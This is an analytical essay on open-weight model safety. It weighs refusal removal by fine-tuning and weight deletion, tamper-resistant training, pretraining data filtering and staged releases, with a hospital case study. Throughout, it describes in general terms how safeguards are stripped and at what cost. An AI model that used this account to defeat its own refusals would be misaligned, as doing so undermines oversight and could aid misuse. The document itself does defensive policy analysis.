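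The effect on fine-tuning depends on how a developer spreads safety out. Backup copies protect against someone who has to find and delete each one, but they help less against training, because gradient updates change every weight that contributes to a refusal together, without anyone having to find them.

The evidence suggests that any benefit would be small. Guo and colleagues' extra safety training greatly reduced the strongest sensitivities of Llama 3.1 8B, but the model still answered most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The experiment isn't a clean test because it did not hold total sensitivity fixed. However, an attacker using harmful examples and more training steps would presumably do even better.

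Tamper resistance doesn't seem to require spreading safety training across many weights. Rosati and colleagues made models very hard to fine-tune by altering just 25 directions in each of five layers, though this didn't hold up against an informed attacker. However widely a developer spreads refusals, the model still contains the knowledge they are meant to withhold.

Spreading safety across more weights makes more sense alongside resistance to fine-tuning than in place of it. A defence that stopped fine-tuning would achieve little if someone could still delete the weights behind refusals, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet studied such deletions adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. One useful experiment would be fairly easy because TAR's models are public. Researchers could apply Wei and colleagues' deletion method to them and to the original Llama,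 and see whether training against simulated attacks had made refusals depend on more weights or fewer.

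## Which work to put first for each kind of release

Researchers and developers disagree about which safety work should come first. There are four main positions:

- Assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and decide whether to release it by testing what it can do without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss.
- Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place, as the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* tried to do.
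- Make safeguards harder to remove, because a higher cost would stop some attackers even if it can't stop them all. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR against attackers with limited computing power.
- Protect the many honest developers who fine-tune models and may damage their refusals by accident. Kim and colleagues' WSR-Tune is one of several methods for this.

A developer can combine these kinds of work, but a small budget won't cover them all. Testing a stripped model or filtering its training data is equally useful whether the refusals depend on 3% of the weights or all of them, so how concentrated the safety training is can affect only the value of the other two.

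### Testing the model without its refusals

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the risk of a release by reporting how often the model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI objects that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Before releasing gpt-oss, it therefore played the role of a group with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It wanted to find out how dangerous such a group could make gpt-oss, and how much this would add to the capabilities other models already offered.

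OpenAI easily removed the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. OpenAI then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

In biology, the resulting model beat o3, OpenAI's hosted model, by one point on one of the company's own tests and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk without advancing the frontier much, which contributed to its decision to release the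 model.

OpenAI itself lists most of the study's limits. The training data were fairly small and the tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. The study didn't train rival open-weight models the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was. It also judged risk only by test scores and left out how easy each model is to fine-tune, which is where any effect of concentrating safety training in few weights would appear.

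Casper and colleagues criticise tampering tests for concentrating on fine-tuning and neglecting other changes, such as deleting weights or merging models. This criticism applies to this study too, though it matters less when the tester has already removed the refusals. A more serious problem is that few developers run such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from harmful fine-tuning before release.

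Comparing a model only with existing ones can also go wrong over time. Suppose every developer releases a model if it scores no more than two points above the best open-weight model so far. Ten releases could then raise the best score by 20 points without anyone breaking the rule. OpenAI recognises this danger and recommends considering absolute risk as well.

A worst-case test measures what attackers could gain from a model but not what defenders could gain, so even a perfect one can't settle whether to release it. Saxe accepts that open-weight models are useful to attackers but still wants American companies to release more of them. Saxe argues that defenders could find and fix flaws first because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. That argument is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the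 human body the way a company patches software.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gets a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to help. *Deep Ignorance* describes the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full data and the others on data from which they had removed much of the biology that might help someone make a weapon.

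The filter began with a list of technical terms. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of them, which was about 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

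Filtering did not noticeably damage the models' knowledge outside biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on weapons-related biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

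This is strong evidence that filtering works better than hiding knowledge, but the attacks were still cheap. Each of the longest took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. The researchers think good training data would be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But once someone has made a dangerous dataset, others can copy it, just as they can copy a stripped model.

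Filtered models could also use dangerous information in their prompts, and they answered well when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in front of each question. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. An attacker with a search tool might therefore recover part of what the filter removed, although someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model.

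These small models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the tests used multiple-choice questions. The same filter may not work as well on a model hundreds of times larger.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model ended up about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar hosted model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving the data was probably too little, since a model that reads about a virus 500 times instead of 1,000 still learns about it.

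### Why filtering protects facts better than refusals

Casper and colleagues conclude from several such studies that filtering out a whole scientific or technical domain gives lasting protection, while filtering for attitudes does not. Removing toxic text, for example, doesn't reliably produce a model that stays polite or keeps refusing harmful requests after someone tampers with it. Protection from filtering out narrow scientific topics hasn't lasted well either.

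*Deep Ignorance* offers a plausible reason. Facts about a particular laboratory technique are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily work them out. Complying with a request needs no special facts, so a handful of training examples can teach it. Some models trained on data without toxic text were easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because a model needs to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

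Data filtering can't replace safety training. It works for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, but does little to prevent fraud, harassment or encouragement of self-harm, which require only ordinary language and a model that doesn't refuse.

Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has since tried filtering on a leading model, removing cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

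The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The new training still added nearly 48 points to K3's score, compared with about 57 without the cuts, so the filter prevented only about a sixth of the gain. DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to Moonshot, so an attacker could recover about half of the lost points by switching to it.

The result is weak evidence about filtering from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts couldn't remove what K3 had already learned in pretraining. General programming skill may also have made up for some of the missing material.

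Even with the filter, the model is capable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June, on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

K3's refusals offered little protection to begin with, so there was little to remove, as with GLM-5.3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without objection.

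### Releasing in stages

A developer unsure of a model's capabilities can offer it first to a few testers, then as a hosted service, and release the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Thinking Machines Lab recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, while helping defenders prepare for the next stage.

A temporary fine-tuning API can be one of these stages. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would then usually avoid restricting what data customers train on, because the purpose is to see what people will do once they have the weights. This is the opposite of the usual advice for hosted models, and it makes sense only while the developer can watch closely and withdraw whatever customers make.

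More technical options are less ready. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but constant communication with those servers slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has approved, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

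Staging a release helps only if the developer is willing to stop it. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October, it also promised to release the weights by 4 November. Twelve days may be enough to find an obvious fault, but not to learn how thousands of customers will misuse a model. The public promise also makes the release harder to cancel. A better plan would name in advance the test results that would delay releasing the weights.

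### How much more expensive removal would have to be

A defence against tampering can be worth having even if experts can defeat it. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on such defences, though they doubt whether anyone can yet build one strong enough to hinder misuse in practice.

As in the earlier cost model, an attacker takes the easiest route, so making safety training harder to remove makes a difference only until another way to get the same help is easier.

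Suppose, using invented figures, that removal costs $50 and the alternative costs $2,000. Making removal ten times as expensive raises the attacker's cost to $500, which would put off some people. Making it 40 times as expensive raises the cost to $2,000, and further resistance adds nothing because the attacker can use the alternative instead.

Current defences seem to be at the low end of this range. In Rosati and colleagues' retest, attackers needed about three to seven times as many steps to restore dangerous knowledge when a model had been trained with TAR. If cost rose in proportion to steps, the $50 attack would cost $150 to $350. In TamperBench, no model kept its refusals under the full set of attacks.

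An attacker's alternative to using the model also depends on the danger. For hacking in late 2026, it is often another open-weight model, so protecting a single model would change little. For biology, an attacker might have to hire an expert or spend years learning, so a defence could help more. A model well ahead of every other open-weight model is also worth protecting, but tamper resistance can only delay misuse for the few months until an unprotected rival catches up.

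If a stripped model can be shared, removing its safety training has to cost even more, by a wide margin, to deter anyone. A company that sells access to the model can spread the expense over its customers. If removal costs $50,000 and 1,000 customers pay for the result, each has to cover only $50. To prevent this, removal would have to cost more than the best-funded seller expects to earn, so a defence that multiplies the cost by ten, or even by a hundred, probably wouldn't be enough.

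I would fund research on tamper resistance, because the possible benefit is large and OpenAI expects future open-weight releases to need something like it. But no developer should yet count it as a reason to release a model that would be dangerous without its refusals.

### Honest developers don't fight back

Defences that fail against attackers may still prevent accidents, because honest developers don't try to get around them. A defence that prevents half of all accidental damage halves the resulting harm, but an attacker who fails with one method can try another.

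Work on accidental loss doesn't need to take much money from preventing a catastrophe. This matters because the main objection to such work is that each accident probably does little harm. Developers can start by retesting refusals after fine-tuning, which costs far less than building a tamper-resistant model, and add methods that preserve safety where the tests show damage. Developers can also use these tests to see which methods work, which is useful because results vary so much from one model to another.

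Data filtering helps here too, but only with the dangers it covers. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked knowledge of dangerous biology after ordinary fine-tuning. But if a model starts encouraging self-harm after the same kind of training, its refusals need to be repaired.

### Priorities for the three cases

| Case | What concentration changes | Work that helps most | What would reverse the judgement |
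|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who holds the weights | Very little, because fine-tuning is cheap and stripped copies are available | Worst-case tests before release, with data filtering for dangerous technical fields | A defence that makes fine-tuning and every other route expensive but leaves deletion cheap |
| A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model | Little that anyone has shown, though it may make small updates more damaging | The provider's checks on the data, the finished model and its use | Proof that spreading safety lets refusals survive any update below a fixed rank, or attacks that regularly pass the checks |
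| An honest developer | Possibly more, if the new task overlaps heavily with safety | Testing refusals after fine-tuning, then repairing them | A controlled experiment in which spreading safety prevents most accidents, or evidence that tests miss most of the damage |

This order of priorities is best supported for people who hold the weights, because the evidence comes from many models and from copies already in circulation with their safety training removed. It is least supported for honest developers, since nobody has changed only how concentrated the safety training is and then measured how much is lost by accident.

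### A hard case: a small developer and many hospitals

Suppose a company with 20 employees wants to release an open-weight medical model. Hospitals will fine-tune it on their own records, which they can't send to an outside provider. Anyone else can download it. The company can't see what people do with the model, can't recall it, and can't afford a worst-case test on OpenAI's scale.

The company probably can't filter the pretraining data either. Few companies of that size pretrain a large model. Most take an existing open-weight model, whose pretraining data somebody else has chosen, and train it further. The company can start with a model trained on filtered data, if a good one exists, but that might not suit hospitals. *Deep Ignorance* left virology and medical genomics out of its test of harmless biology because they overlapped so much with the material it aimed to remove. A hospital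 laboratory needs both subjects. It could supply the missing facts from its own reference books, since filtered models use such information well, but somebody would have to check that this is reliable enough for medical work.

Attackers can already remove the refusals from the starting model, so to assess misuse, the company needs to know whether its medical training adds dangerous ability. It can test this by removing the refusals from both models and comparing them on weapons-related biology. If the medical model does no better, publishing it adds little risk of this kind of misuse. If it does much better, the company should keep the weights private or give them only to hospitals it has checked, though any of them could leak a copy.

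That leaves accidents, which are likely to be the larger problem. If 200 hospitals each fine-tuned the model three times a year, 60 damaged models would go into use each year at the invented rates from the earlier example of accidental damage, or 12 with a good test. The company can write one test for all 200 hospitals, few of which could write a good one themselves.

The test needs more than an ordinary list of harmful requests. It should include similar questions from clinicians and patients, and count both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. A pharmacist may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, while a patient asking the same question late at night may be in danger. The company could also supply a few dozen safety examples for repairing a model that fails. Guo and colleagues restored a model's refusals with as few as ten examples, although nobody has shown that this works for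 medical models.

Concentrated safety training might matter more here than in most ordinary fine-tuning. Hospital records often mention overdoses, poisons and self-harm, so training on them could alter many of the parts of the model that produce refusals. The company could test this by fine-tuning two versions on sample records, one with ordinary safety training and one with its refusals spread across more weights. If refusals survived much better in the second version, spreading safety training should be a high priority for the company, though hospitals would still have to test their own models.

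Tamper resistance would come last, and it could do harm. Some of the strongest defences make all fine-tuning difficult, including the fine-tuning hospitals need. A hospital that couldn't adapt the protected model might choose one with weaker safety training and no test.
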